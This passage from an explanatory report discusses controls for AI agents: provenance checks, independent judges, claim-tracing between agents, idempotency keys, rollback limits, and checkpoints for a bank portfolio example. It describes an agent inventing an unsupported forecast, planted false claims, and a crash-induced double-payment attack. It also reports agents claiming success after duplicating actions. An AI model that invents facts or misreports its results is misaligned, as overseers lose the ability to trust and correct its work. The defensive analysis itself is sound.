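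Two experiments suggest that choosing checks by what is at stake also saves money. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) adjusted how it checked stored facts to the action that would rely on them. This cost 38.3% less than checking everything, and no harmful action passed the check, although overall harm was still 7.0%. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), checks triggered by events in the run cost substantially less per task than checks every three, five or seven steps. Fixed intervals were still competitive in accuracy on one of the two tests, which had long runs.

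### What would have reached real failures

Wang and colleagues judged which controls would have reached the errors in their 95 failed runs. A control counted if it inspected something that would have revealed the error and could act on the part of the system that contained the error. Several controls could reach the same run, but at most one was labeled the most direct.

| Control | Runs it would have reached | Runs in which it was the most direct |
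|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the agent ignored | 70 | 11 |
| Task statement fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Rechecking a belief against the outside world | 41 | 17 |
| Rule for ending a stalled run | 38 | 14 |
| Record of where each fact came from | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Tests | 20 | 8 |
| Saved state | 1 | 0 |

Provenance checks were most often the direct control, mainly because they would have rejected invented facts when the agent tried to store them. An independent judge would have had the evidence needed to detect an error in the most runs, but models often miss mistakes even when they have it.

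A saved state scores so low partly because it can't detect errors. Wang and colleagues therefore judged separately whether returning the agent to the moment before the error would have been enough. They concluded that it would in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have made the same error again. In the other four, the error had already reached shared records, which restoring the agent's own state would not change.

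Making a new plan didn't solve the problem either. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, but only four of these responses removed even part of the error. The agents typically changed the next action and left the false belief in their context. Similarly, if a program rejected the bank agent's 114% weight for breaking a limit, the agent could cut the weight to 100% and leave the 8% on the sheet.

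These counts are Claude's judgements from the logs; nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. The sample also has no successful runs, so it can't show how much good work the same controls would have blocked.

### Removing a false claim

A proper response has to deal with the claim itself. For the bank, it would have four parts:

1. Mark the 8% as false or unsupported, and keep that mark where later steps will read it. If the agent only deletes the number, it may invent it again.
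2. Find everything derived from it, which means the weights, the scenario results, the memo and any orders. The risk estimates came from past prices, so they can stay.
3. Discard those results and redo them with a sourced forecast. If there isn't one, stop and ask.
4. Cancel any orders that the broker has not yet carried out, and decide whether to reverse the others.

The second part is difficult without good records. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an error passed through a median of five recorded links before the failure became visible. In 85 of the 95 runs, it had spread to at least two kinds of state. If an error had spread from an agent's notes into a message to another agent, for example, clearing the notes would have left the message in place.

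If each stored result lists its inputs, a program can use those lists to find which results to discard after an error. Otherwise, an investigator has to work out which errors caused which. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) test a suspected link by repairing the earlier error, rerunning the agent's later reasoning with the tool results unchanged, and checking whether the later error disappears. This provides stronger evidence than the order of events, but it takes a lot of work that the harness could have avoided by recording the inputs.

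Xie and colleagues built a system that traces claims between agents. It intercepts each message, splits it into single claims and compares them with a graph of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from confirmed ones. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the system blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. The system has three settings for claims that are neither confirmed nor contradicted. The low-intervention setting forwards them with a warning label, the balanced setting verifies those from influential agents, and the strict setting verifies them all.

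They planted false claims in the messages of three agent teams. A result counted as safe if it was usable and free of the planted claim:

| Method | Safe results | Tokens per safe result | Seconds per safe result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Low intervention | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The balanced setting did almost as well as the strict one with about half the tokens, which supports putting the checks that use the most tokens where many other agents depend on the answer. Two other methods kept the planted claim out of the final result in 79% and 76% of runs, but mostly by interrupting the work. Only 11% and 16% of their runs, respectively, produced a safe result.

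Detection alone made almost no difference. When the researchers left the checks on but turned off blocking and rewriting, the planted claim stayed out of the final result in 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% with no protection.

These were simulated attacks, and the researchers had built a knowledge base for verifying claims, but the bank has no confirmed forecast for fund A that could contradict the 8%. The low-intervention setting would therefore forward the number with a label, and an optimiser that reads only numbers would ignore the label. The "rollback" in this system also means sending a message back before other agents read it, which is much easier than undoing work they have already done.

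### Why a restored agent may pay twice

A restore brings back only what the harness saved. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several systems. LangGraph saves messages and intermediate results, Cline saves project files along with the task history, and E2B saves a whole virtual computer, including its running programs. None of them can restore a bank account or an inbox to an earlier state.

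*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how restoring an agent to a checkpoint can cause a double payment. An agent sends Bob $500 with a new reference number. The program that should confirm the receipt then crashes the agent, and the harness restores it to a point before the payment. The agent has no record of having paid, so it pays again. An ordinary program would usually reuse the first reference number, and the bank would recognise the repeat. But a language model writes the request again with a different number, so the bank treats it as a new payment and Bob receives $1,000.

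In a small test by Zheng and colleagues with simulated services, all 10 restored runs repeated the action, and none of the 10 runs without a restore did. They present this as an attack in which an attacker causes the crash, but an accidental crash at the same moment would have the same effect.

An agent can also send a payment twice without restoring a checkpoint. If a request times out, the agent can't tell whether the service ignored it, carried it out or is still working on it. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on such faults in simulated services. When the action had already gone through and only the reply was lost, leading models checked before retrying, and they repeated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, the same check found nothing, and they repeated the action in 56% of runs. Agents reported success in 90% of the runs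 in which they had duplicated an action.

The best remedy in Li's tests was an idempotency key, a reference number that a service will act on only once. Offering one for every action cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. A key works only if the retry carries the same one. A reference number didn't prevent Bob's double payment because the restored agent had lost the original. The harness should therefore create the key and store it where a restore won't touch it. Zheng and colleagues also proposed, but had not yet built, a log of irreversible actions that would return the recorded result if a restored agent tried to repeat one.

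A partial restore can also invalidate an approval. Cline lets users restore files and task history separately. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent removes malware, scans the clean files and records that they passed. If someone then restores the old files but keeps the record, the agent may release the malware as verified. A bank that restored an old plan but kept the committee's approval would have a similar problem. The approval should therefore name the exact version of the plan it covers.

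*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback more broadly, as a restore plus actions that compensate for effects outside the agent. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), current systems rarely reverse such effects, and tests that involve real actions don't score reversal. Reversal can also be expensive. If trading cost 0.1% of the amount traded, reversing the bank's €167 million of orders would cost €167,000, even if prices hadn't moved. Holding the orders until every check has passed is cheaper.

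### Checkpoints for the bank's seven steps

Some of these responses need a person with the authority to stop the agent. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, argues that banks need to establish who can intervene, as well as what they delegate and what an error would cost. For the portfolio in the illustration, the checkpoints could look like this:

| Step | Check | Error caught | Response |
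|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gather forecasts | Every fund has an entry in the research files | The missing forecast for fund A | Ask the researchers for one, or leave the fund out |
| 2. Write the assumption sheet | Each number matches a cited file, fund and unit | The invented 8% | Reject the row and return to step 1 |
| 3. Estimate risk | Ordinary code recalculates the estimates from past prices | Wrong price data or faulty arithmetic | Correct the estimates before the optimiser uses them |
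| 4. Optimise | Weights stay within limits, and a rerun uses slightly different forecasts | The 114% weight and its dependence on one forecast | Recheck the forecast before changing the weight |
| 5. Test scenarios | The bank includes cases in which only one fund falls | The large bet on A against B | Return to the forecasts behind the bet |
| 6. Write the memo | A reviewer who can open the files traces the main figures to their sources | A false claim that passed the earlier checks | Mark it false, discard what depends on it and redo that work |
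| 7. Prepare the orders | Orders match the approved version, and a separate log shows that none has already gone out | A changed, oversized or repeated order | Block it; if it may have gone out, ask the broker before retrying, and have a person decide on any reversal |
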